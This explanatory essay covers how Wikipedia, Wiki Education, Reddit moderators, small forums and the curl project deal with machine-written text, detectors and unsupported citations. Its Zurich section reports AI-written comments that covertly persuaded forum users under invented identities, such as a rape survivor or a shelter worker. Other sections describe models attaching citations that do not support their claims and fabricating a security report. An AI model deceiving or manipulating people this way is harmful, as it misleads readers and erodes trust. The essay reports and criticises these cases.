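This protects people who write formally or learned English from textbooks, because anyone can check that their sources support what they wrote. On Stack Overflow, showing that an answer was right did not clear a person accused of pasting it from ChatGPT. Wikipedia's March guideline also covers correct text, but accuracy counts in a person's favour when editors decide whether to punish them.

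The protection is much weaker once editors have decided that someone habitually uses AI. They may undo that person's edits to existing articles without reviewing each one, and propose articles the person wrote alone for a special form of deletion. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content justifies this by assuming that the whole series of edits breaks the rules. This saves checking, as suspending accounts did on Stack Overflow, but if editors misjudged the person, they would remove good work along with the bad.

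### The case against a ban

A ban on machine-written text can help editors who find a violation, even if other violations go unnoticed. Critics say such bans are unenforceable, and someone who carefully edits a chatbot's output, or runs an agent that does so, will probably escape notice. But editors also miss some violations of most other Wikipedia rules. Before November 2025, an editor who found a generated article that did not qualify for speedy deletion had to show what was wrong with it, claim by claim. Now the editor can point to the guideline. Hannah Clover, an editor who won Wikipedia's main annual award in 2024, told Adair that the community had long frowned on machine-written text and that it was good to have this in writing.

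Another objection is that bans punish honesty. TomWikiAssist admitted it was an AI agent and was blocked, while an agent that denied it might have lasted longer. People also have little reason to mention a chatbot if doing so gets their article deleted. In 2023 a column in *Slate* recommended openness and human supervision instead, and some longtime contributors worried that Wikipedia was losing its boldness. The exceptions only partly address this objection. People can now safely say they used a model for grammar, but not that they used it to draft a paragraph, even if they then verified every sentence.

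The hardest objection to answer is that the ban removes accurate text. Wiki Education, a charity that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, runs the detector Pangram on students' work. It says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* that it does this because flagged text is very likely to fail verification, not to catch cheats. Wikipedia's essay on large language models also argues that pasting unchecked text is unfair, because editors informally expect each other to put real effort into their contributions so that others need not clean them up.

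Neither reply covers people who have checked the generated text. But Wikipedia probably loses less by banning checked text than Stack Overflow does. A programmer can test a generated answer in a minute without being able to write it, so Stack Overflow's ban may exclude answers that nobody else would have supplied. An editor verifying a Wikipedia paragraph has to find and read the passage behind each claim, and can usually write the paragraph after doing that. Wikipedia's ban most affects people who read English well but find it hard to write, and they can still have a model correct their own drafts.

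The guideline's stated reason will weaken if models learn to match each claim to a source that supports it. Lebleu said in 2025 that editors could revisit any decision as the technology changed. Other editors have a reason that would still apply if models improved. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the challenges AI would pose for Wikipedia, told Adair that it matters to editors "that our content be written by humans", and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, thought the new rule was still too lenient.

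Supporters of the ban still accept AI for other tasks. According to *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that agents could alert editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. But he said the site would not let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough". One of the cleanup volunteers has built an AI tool that compares citations with the claims attached to them. Lebleu says it also makes mistakes, so an editor still has to open the source.

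## Wiki Education checks the citations in flagged articles

In the summer of 2025, about half the staff of Wiki Education spent a month checking the sources cited in articles that a detector had flagged as machine-written. The charity brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, most of them students. Its staff had begun to notice bold type and bulleted lists in odd places, which chatbots often produce. They worried more about whether the text was accurate, since other editors can easily fix formatting.

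### Real sources, missing claims

Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, used the detector Pangram to check all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. It flagged 178 of them, about 6%, all created after ChatGPT's release. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, the staff expected to find references to publications that did not exist. Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The rest cited real publications on relevant subjects.

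But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, because the sources did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule would have caught few of these 178 articles, because at most a dozen or so could have qualified for having invented references. A quick read would not have caught them either, since most of the edits Wiki Education eventually reverted had looked acceptable at first.

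The staff moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed some for deletion. Other editors then cancelled several of those proposals. Wiki Education thinks the cleanup took far longer than the participants had spent creating the articles. It also concluded that its staff could research and write an article faster than they could verify a machine-written one.

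### Why a missing claim is hard to find

Suppose a biography of a botanist called Edith Hartley includes the sentence "In 1911 Hartley moved to Leeds, where she taught at a girls' school," and cites an obituary in a botanical journal. If a chatbot made up the obituary, an editor can look up the volume and page in the journal's index and find an article about ferns instead. This takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of Hartley.

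If the obituary is real, the same search finds it, and a hurried editor may stop there. But checking the claim requires getting the text, perhaps through a library, and reading all four pages, because the move to Leeds could be mentioned anywhere. The editor finds only that Hartley taught for some years in the north of England, which resembles the claim but gives neither the year nor the city.

Even then, the editor doesn't know whether the sentence is false. Hartley may have moved to Leeds in 1911, and the chatbot may have learned this from another source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes how a model can answer from memory and then choose a citation that agrees with what it has written. The citation makes it look as if the claim came from that source.

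Failed verification is therefore a poor measure of how many claims are false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, but the share it found to be false stayed below 2%. The paper concludes that the models did not make more false claims about obscure subjects, but the audit cannot establish this because some of the claims it could not check may also have been false. Wikipedia's verifiability policy treats false and unverifiable claims alike, because a reader who cannot find the evidence cannot tell which kind a claim is.

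### Asking authors to quote their sources

From the autumn term of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them. Anyone whose text it flagged received an automatic email. If the text was in a live article, staff removed it unless the participant, an instructor or another Wikipedia editor had already done so. In new training, Wiki Education told participants never to paste text from a chatbot into Wikipedia, though they could use one to look for sources or for gaps in an article.

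Wiki Education explained in a mid-2026 update that a participant who wants to restore flagged text must confirm every claim and quote the paragraph that supports it. The participant who wrote the Hartley article would have to quote the line about teaching in the north, and it would be obvious that the year and city are missing from it. Participants now have to search the source themselves, so the reviewer only has to compare a sentence with a paragraph.

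Checking citations also avoids an argument about who wrote the text. Many students insisted that they had written the flagged passages themselves, and some instructors were uneasy about relying on a detector. Wiki Education found it more productive to ask whether the sources contained the claims. Many of the instructors who tried to check the claims against the sources concluded for themselves that chatbots could not write verifiable text for Wikipedia.

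A participant could ask a chatbot to invent a quotation, but the reviewer can catch this by searching the source for the exact words. A real quotation taken out of context is harder to catch, because the reviewer may have to read the surrounding pages. Wiki Education's check is more lenient than Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline. Someone who pasted a paragraph from a chatbot and then found a supporting passage for each claim could pass the check and still break the guideline.

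### Fewer alerts than projected

Wiki Education reports several percentages that are easy to confuse because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (178 of 3,078) | new articles that Pangram flagged | 2022 to mid-2025 |
| 22% (314 of 1,406) | alerts that concerned live articles | second half of 2025 |
| 3% (217 of 6,357) | new editors with more than one alert | autumn 2025 |
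| 5% | participants with an alert on a live article | autumn 2025 |
| just above 10% | student work that Pangram flagged | after the alerts began, reported in mid-2026 |

Most of the 1,406 alerts concerned practice exercises and drafts. Some were mistakes, because Pangram often misjudged bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Wiki Education stopped sending emails about those exercises and began removing formatting before testing a text. The 314 alerts on live articles could involve at most 4.9% of the 6,357 people, so the 5% figure is plausible only if almost every one of those alerts concerned a different person.

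Wiki Education describes the 10% figure in one place as a share of articles and in another as a share of the content that students added. Neither can be compared directly with a share of participants, so the figure does not show that machine-written contributions doubled in 2026. Most of the flagged text was in drafts or exercises.

As evidence of success, Wiki Education compares the 5% of participants who had alerts on live articles with the 25% it had expected. It got the 25% figure by extending the earlier trend, which might have levelled off without any alerts. A fairer test would have been to turn the alerts on in half of the courses first and record Pangram's results for the rest without telling anyone. Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* counts 343 courses that autumn, easily enough for such a comparison.

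Some better evidence suggests that the alerts changed what students did. Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi and Ross have been studying the students' use of AI over time. They appear to have reported results so far only through Wiki Education's posts. In their graph, which Wiki Education published in its update, the flagged share rises from near zero after ChatGPT's release to a peak in spring 2025, then falls once the alerts and new guidance began that autumn. Because the rise had been steady, its reversal just as the new policy started is hard to dismiss as chance.

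However, students who know that a detector checks their work have a reason to disguise machine-written text as well as to stop using it, and either would lower the number of alerts. Wiki Education says it has no good way to assess how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and it expects programs that disguise such text to improve. When the researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through Pangram, it classified all of them as human. This suggests that false accusations are rare, but not that Pangram catches most machine-written text.

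### How often ordinary citations fail

The staff checked only flagged articles, so they could not say how often the other 2,900 would have failed. They also knew a detector had flagged these articles, which may have made them stricter. They could have mixed in a sample of unflagged articles, or of student articles from before ChatGPT, and had colleagues check the citations without knowing which articles had been flagged.

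Research suggests that unsupported claims are common in ordinary Wikipedia articles. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined 1,485 biographies, most of which had featured in earlier fact-checking research, so chatbots probably wrote little of the text. They split each sentence into claims and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the claims with the web pages cited for them. In the main text of the articles, 26.5% of the claims had no support in those pages. The published version (2026) puts the figure at about 30%.

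These estimates probably include claims that an editor would accept. Writers sometimes put one reference at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and the method can then count a supported sentence as unsupported. The model was also imperfect, although on 160 test claims it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. The estimates leave out books and pages behind paywalls, which the researchers could not check on a large scale.

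Wiki Education's wording suggests that one unsupported sentence was enough for an article to fail verification. If each claim had an independent 26.5% chance of lacking support, an article with ten cited claims would have a 95% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.735^10). By that standard, nearly every ordinary biography would fail too, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence that machine-written articles are worse. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, told a Wiki Education panel that he could always find some way in which flagged text failed verification, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

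The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is much stronger evidence. That failure rate is far above the rate for ordinary biographies, and apparently above the rate for other newcomers. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a public log of software work, a Wikimedia Foundation researcher describes checking 51 claims that people with fewer than ten edits added in December 2025. The sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. Most of the remaining claims had sources that were in other languages or behind paywalls. The sample is small and may include machine-written claims, but its claims held up much better than those in the flagged articles.

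Chatbots do not always cite sources this badly. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study of seven models in which 50 to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. But for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements lacked support, close to the rate for Wikipedia's biographies. The citations in the students' articles may have been worse because some of the chatbots they used named sources without opening them. The two similar rates come from studies that covered different subjects and used different methods, so they do not show that such a model cites as reliably as a Wikipedia editor.

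Pangram therefore seems to have helped the staff find some very bad articles, though nobody knows how many others it missed. Checking all 49,500 references that students added in autumn 2025 would have taken 4,125 hours at an assumed five minutes each, which is more than a year of full-time work for two people.

### Using AI to check citations

A program that compared claims with sources would help all Wikipedia editors, even when they didn't suspect that a chatbot had written an article. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes software that Wikipedia already uses to look for statements without citations, but this software finds little in a machine-written article with a reference after every sentence. In 2022, Meta released a model that could check whether hundreds of thousands of citations supported the claims. Volunteers have since built smaller tools,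 and Wikimedia's developers began discussing one of their own after reading about the 178 articles.

Such a tool often cannot read the source. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the program could not check about 10% of new citations, mostly because they lacked a web link, and about 25% of the linked sites blocked it. Paywalls and badly structured pages stopped it in other cases, so it could not assess almost half of the citations in total.

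Deciding which words a citation should support is also difficult. One sentence in the researcher's sample said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to join a major label when it signed with A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four claims in it, and the first fifty sentences averaged 4.5. An editor might accept a source that confirmed the signing and the year, since other sources can establish that A&M was a major label. A program that required support for every detail would reject it. In another test, a model required the source to confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter was American. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, existing tools also have trouble when several references support different parts of one sentence.

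In *AI Source Verification*, Alaexis reports that one of the volunteers' tools catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly questions fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis found a genuine problem in roughly 2% to 5% of references, far fewer than Walden and colleagues' method would suggest, probably because an editor overlooks gaps that a program would count. If the tool wrongly questions 15% of good citations, only about 20% of its warnings are right when 5% of citations are unsupported, and about 9% when 2% are.

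English Wikipedia's visual editor recorded 78,460 edits that added a citation in December 2025. If a tool with these error rates could read half of them, and 5% of the citations were unsupported, editors would receive about 7,000 warnings a month, and roughly 5,600 of them would be wrong. The tool would be much more useful on articles like the ones Wiki Education reviewed. If 80% of an article's citations were unsupported, 95% of the warnings would be right. A detector that finds such articles without checking their citations could therefore make a citation checker more precise.

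Different checkers can also reach very different conclusions about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. The number of bad citations a tool reports in an article may thus depend heavily on which checker someone chose.

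A checker may do particularly badly when a model has written from memory. *Cited but Unused* altered the relevant fact in every passage it gave the models, so any claim written from memory contradicted the passage it cited. It then tested whether a small checking program could tell these claims from ones based on the passage. For one model, the program scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, and it gave the claims from memory higher support scores on average. Larger programs may do better, but the result suggests that a checker can treat a passage as support for a claim just because both are about the same subject.

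For now, these tools work best as aids for editors. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) gave experienced Wikipedia editors an AI system that looked for contradictory claims in the encyclopedia and showed them the evidence. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions with its help. Fully automatic detection remained much less reliable.

### When the source is machine-written

Checking a citation against its source assumes that the source is worth citing. Suppose an article on a machine-written news site repeats that Edith Hartley moved to Leeds in 1911. An editor who finds the old obituary inadequate could cite this article instead. The claim would match the source, and the editor could quote a whole paragraph in support, but there would be no better evidence that Hartley ever lived in Leeds.

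The website might have taken the claim from Wikipedia. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) points to cases documented by 2009 in which newspapers repeated made-up claims from Wikipedia and editors later cited the newspapers as proof. Chatbots can speed up this loop because they pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, as Ross told the Wiki Education panel.

LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to French-language news sites that were largely machine-written. The references cited 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 such sites that Next, a French technology news outlet, had identified. In January 2025, Next had known of only about 1,000. The references do not show that the Wikipedia articles are machine-written or that their claims are false. An editor may have trusted a site that looked like a newspaper, and some of these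 sites are designed to look like one to earn advertising money or spread propaganda.

Next identifies the sites by reading them, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a statement by Next and Wikimédia France, the charity that supports Wikipedia in France. Next had earlier given Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800 sites that Wikipedia cited, and the editors' checks found no false positives. A whole site is easier to judge than a single paragraph because a reader can compare dozens of articles and see who claims to have written them. One decision can also cover every reference to that site.

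Next and Wikimédia France now plan to remove existing references and block new ones. In December 2026, volunteers set out to clean up the references to 31 sites in 31 days. At that pace, cleaning up all 2,187 sites would take almost six years, though they can save a lot of work by starting with the sites that Wikipedia cites most.

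## Reddit and smaller forums police without a reliable test

Wikipedia editors can check a doubtful sentence against the source it cites, but many Reddit posts cite nothing, so moderators often have only the text and the poster's history to judge by. Reddit lets each subreddit decide whether to allow machine-written posts, and its volunteer moderators must enforce the decision.

### What moderators objected to

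Lloyd and colleagues interviewed their fifteen moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Together the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers looked for communities that restricted machine-written posts, so the interviews help explain why moderators oppose such posts but not how common that opposition is.

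Nine of the moderators objected that the posts were vague, repetitive or inaccurate. Ten had social objections. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, said that feeding a prompt to ChatGPT takes away the practice. On r/changemyview, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, a moderator asked how anyone could change your view "when you haven't actually stated your view at all".

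Eight moderators worried that machine-written text would make existing kinds of abuse harder to control. Reddit users earn points called karma when others like their posts, and some communities only let people with enough karma post. A moderator of r/news described an influence campaign whose accounts had built up karma with automated comments. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters posted machine-written advertisements disguised as a user's own research.

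Better models would resolve some of the objections about quality, but stories written by ChatGPT would defeat the purpose of r/WritingPrompts even if they were better than its members' stories.

r/CryptoCurrency at first let people use AI for part of a post if they said so. Many didn't say so, the quality of posts fell, and members voted for a ban. Seven of the fifteen moderators said they saw fewer machine-written posts after their communities adopted rules. Nobody checked this independently, and people may have disguised their posts better instead of stopping.

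### How many communities have rules

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, measured how common such rules are. In July 2023 and again in November 2024, they collected the published rules of public subreddits with more than ten subscribers. They used a language model to find the rules about AI, after refining its instructions until its labels closely matched a person's. The table covers the English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

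| | With an AI rule, July 2023 | With an AI rule, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278 subreddits) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The overall share is low partly because more than two-thirds of the subreddits had no published rules. Among those with rules, about 4% had one about AI by November 2024.

In the full November 2024 collection, 57% of the AI rules concerned images or art, and only 7% specifically mentioned text. Communities about art or celebrities made up nearly a third of the subreddits with AI rules, but only 6% of those whose rules didn't cover AI. Question-and-answer communities were no more likely than others to have an AI rule. Support groups were less likely to have one, perhaps because their members already agreed about AI, and the researchers think communities mostly write rules after a dispute.

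The most common reasons in the rules were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Fewer than 1% of the rules, about 37 of 4,458, mentioned inaccuracy, which had been central to Stack Overflow's case for its ban. That is partly because many of the rules are about pictures. Moderators may also worry about accuracy without putting it in a rule, since more than two-fifths of the rules gave none of the reasons the researchers listed. The survey also left out anything a community had written elsewhere, such as in a wiki or an announcement.

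### The signs moderators used

Even with a published rule, moderators have to work out which posts break it. Twelve of the fifteen interviewed looked for patterns in the text, such as stock phrases or repeated points. Six checked the poster's history for signs such as a sudden change in style, and four noticed when a post didn't fit the way people usually wrote in their community. Lloyd and colleagues left the exact signs out of their paper to avoid helping people evade detection.

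Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into AI detectors, even though they knew the detectors were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts tried one that flagged every poem. On r/changemyview, moderators combined several checks and tried to talk to the poster before deciding.

All this takes time. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watched an account for a while to avoid banning someone who had not used ChatGPT. The delay can leave a bad answer online for longer. Ordinary members were less careful. A moderator of a politics forum said members accused each other of posting machine-written comments, which the moderator considered uncivil.

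Most of the fifteen were confident that their signs worked and did not seem aware that they might be biased, for instance against newcomers or people writing in a second language. Their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy because they rarely find out about their mistakes. The same problem made Stack Exchange's dispute over its moderators' judgement hard to settle.

### What expert moderators can see

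Two of the fifteen were moderators of r/AskHistorians, where knowledgeable people write detailed answers to history questions. One called ChatGPT's answers "truthy-seeming" because they often included fake citations, and feared that readers would believe answers that looked well researched.

Suppose an answer about brewing in medieval England cites a 1987 book by a real economic historian. Most readers would see a respectable name and a plausible title. A specialist who knows the historian's work may realise at once that the book doesn't exist, and can confirm it in a library catalogue. If the book is real but doesn't contain the claim, the specialist may still know that the claim is wrong. A specialist who doesn't know has to check the book, like any other reader.

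Experienced moderators also know how people on r/AskHistorians usually write. One said that regular contributors share a way of explaining history to non-experts, and that machine-written answers felt more formal. Formality is a less reliable sign than a fake citation, because a historian answering for the first time might also write formally.

The moderators' knowledge of history matters most when an answer's style suggests one decision and its content another. One moderator imagined an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and translates it with ChatGPT, and called this "a perfectly viable way" to use the tool. A moderator who relied on style might remove the answer because it read like machine-written text, but one who knew the subject could see that the history was sound.

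These are two people's accounts of their own work. The study did not measure how many false answers they caught, or whether they caught more than ordinary readers would have.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members. Users there can award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive language models were.

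According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment. Models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. The researchers then posted it from one of their accounts, usually about fifteen minutes after the original post and never sooner than ten.

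| Kind of comment | How the researchers produced it | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Models saw only the post | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | Models also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community style | A model had extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human, for comparison | Members' direct replies to posts | 3% (2–3%) |

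All three kinds did better than the average human comment, but that average includes hasty replies, whereas each machine-written comment had been chosen over fifteen others. Still, the researchers found that the personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of the individual members they used for comparison. The guesses about the poster made no clear difference, although they were among the most controversial parts of the experiment.

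The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but they excluded every post that had since disappeared, so the rates cover only 478. People may have deleted their posts more often when nobody had changed their minds, which would make the comments look more persuasive than they were. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is well below the rates for the generic and personalised comments, but more than twice the human average.

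Many of the comments relied on invented identities or experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from a public archive. In 43%, the supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnic group, and 65% appealed to personal experience. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

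No member or moderator had uncovered the experiment by the time the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling members on 26 April, in a post titled *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. They listed the thirteen accounts that were still active and left the comments up so that members could read them in context.

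### What readers' silence shows

The researchers' draft says that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Yet the forum banned undisclosed machine-written comments, and its moderators had experience looking for them. In the 2023 interviews, one moderator had said that a suspicious post often read very differently from the same person's replies to other users. That comparison is little help when a machine writes everything an account posts. These accounts also gave readers few replies to compare, because the 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions.

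But nobody asked readers to identify machine-written comments, and most had come to argue about a topic. Some may have had doubts and kept quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they explained that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing these fake accounts, which suggests that members thought it normally restricted such talk. Readers could also have reported comments privately without the researchers knowing. The experiment therefore shows that machine-written comments can go publicly unchallenged for months, but not how often readers would recognise one if asked, which tests of practised readers try to measure.

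Reddit's own defences stopped more of the accounts than its readers did. Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, so the bans may have been based more on how the accounts behaved than on what they wrote. The remaining accounts collected more than 10,000 karma, enough to make them look well established.

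The comments are easier to tell apart from human replies when many are examined together. Half of those that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were between 200 and 256 words long. The comments were also more adversarial than human replies on the forum and cited outside sources more heavily. A program that compared hundreds of comments might pick up such patterns, but a reader usually sees one comment at a time.

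The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the comments were right. A delta shows that a comment changed someone's mind, but the comment might have done so with a sound argument, a false statistic or an invented career. About 75% of the archived comments appealed to an outside source, but Jaidka and Ahmed's categories don't record whether the source supported the claim. The invented experiences were false, and readers had no source to check them against. There is therefore no way to tell whether the people who awarded deltas ended up with more accurate views.

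### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. They said they had reviewed every comment to prevent harm. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team replied that they would have refused permission and that the forum's members had not agreed to be studied or profiled. They also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving the forum's members, by using a downloaded copy of their discussions.

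The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the model that profiled members falsely stated that those members had given informed consent. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

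The harm may extend beyond the people who received the comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Members who lose that trust may start to suspect each other, leaving moderators with more accusations to handle.

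### Smaller forums

The Python language's forum runs on Discourse, an open-source program that many smaller communities use to host their own forums. When its members discussed banning AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT's release, some were already worried about false accusations. One admitted in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* that they had wrongly accused someone on Stack Overflow. Another, who worked at OpenAI, said that people had shown them strange code they suspected was ChatGPT's, but that most of it was not, and that confused beginners have always written strange code.

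Members of the Python forum suggested reporting a suspicious post to the moderators instead of accusing its author in public. Another suggestion was to say that the code didn't make sense and ask whether the person had written it or copied it. A beginner who had copied it from a bad tutorial could answer without feeling accused. This approach also points out the problem with the code, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

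A Discourse forum operator describes a more automated approach in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on Discourse's support site. New members had been posting long, formal topics that read "more like a thesis than communication", and moderating them took a small team a lot of time and led to arguments. The operator set up a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check new members' topics in the main categories for signs of machine writing. It flags suspect topics and sends their authors a polite explanation with some advice. Moderators can release topics flagged by mistake. Checking only new members' topics makes sense if a larger share of them is machine-written than of established members' topics, because each flag is then more likely to be right.

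The operator says that the program has been "very accurate", has saved a lot of time and has avoided conflict, but gives no error rates. Moderators could count the flags they overturn, but this would miss some mistakes, because they might trust the program too readily and a newcomer whose topic it wrongly flagged might leave instead of objecting. Such departures would also look like less conflict. Running the program on topics from before ChatGPT, as Stack Exchange did with its detectors, would give a false positive rate, and carefully checking some topics it let through would give an idea of what it misses.

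The operator complained mainly about tone, so a program that looks for the style of machine writing is well suited to the job. On a forum where the problem was wrong answers, the same program could let through a short, chatty reply that recommended a setting that doesn't exist.

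## The curl project and false security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers all over the world. Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains it. Anyone can tell the team about a suspected vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Unlike the moderators of a history forum, the people who check these reports can often test a claim by running code.

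From April 2019 to January 2026, people could earn money for valid reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such reward schemes. By 2024 a minor flaw earned about $500 and a serious one almost $5,000. Of the first 477 reports, 15.4% described real vulnerabilities, 19.4% ordinary bugs and 65.3% neither, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes, but long, well-presented ones took longer.

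### A false report from December 2023

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a method of exchanging messages over an open connection. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker take control. The claimed flaw had a severity score of 8.6, according to Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024).

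Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the report looked better than the average first report from a stranger. It was neatly organised and written in good English, and it proposed a fix. The person who submitted it also had a decent reputation score on HackerOne.

The claim was based on curl's use of `strcpy`, a standard function that copies text without checking whether it will fit. This is dangerous unless the surrounding code checks the length first, and Hackaday points out that curl's code did. A model that had learned to associate the function with overflows could write a convincing report without accounting for those checks.

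Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He then asked the user exactly where it happened. The user answered several rounds of questions with more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He could not be sure that a language model had written the replies, but he did not need to be, because the code contained no overflow.

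An earlier false report had taken much less work. Its author said Google's chatbot Bard had found the problem, which made Stenberg suspicious from the start.

### Valid reports by year

curl's *Project status dashboard* gives yearly counts for HackerOne. It does not label the columns, but they agree with totals that Stenberg has published. "AI slop" is the team's label for worthless reports that it believes came from a model.

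| Year | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 5 (5%) | – |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 (10%) | – |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 (18%) | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 (28%) | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 (18%) | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 (13%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 (7%) | 37 |
| 2026, to 25 January | 25 | 0 | 4 |

The curl team confirmed about as many vulnerabilities in 2025 as in 2024, but had to read about fifteen reports for each confirmed vulnerability, up from eight. Reports labelled as slop account for only a third of the increase. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that "human slop" was growing too. He used the term for equally bad reports that the team could not immediately attribute to AI, though it often suspected AI had been used.

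Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. At those rates, the eight bad reports that arrived in one week of July 2025 would have taken between 12 and 96 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

### Bans, publicity and the end of rewards

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as baseless, but newcomers can get around both this penalty and bans by opening another account. In May 2025 Stenberg nevertheless announced that the curl team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Reporters also had to say whether they had used AI, and those who had could expect questions testing whether they understood their own report. Stenberg added in the same statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that the project had not yet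 seen a single valid report made with AI's help.

The team also tried to embarrass people who sent false reports. It publishes reports, valid or not, after dealing with them, and Stenberg, under the username bagder, keeps a list called *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's threat to "ban you and ridicule you in public". None of this stopped the false reports. In one week of December 2025 the team received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. Public ridicule probably has little effect on people who use pseudonyms or believe the chatbot is right.

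Stenberg had also considered charging a fee and refunding it for valid reports. He thought this would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

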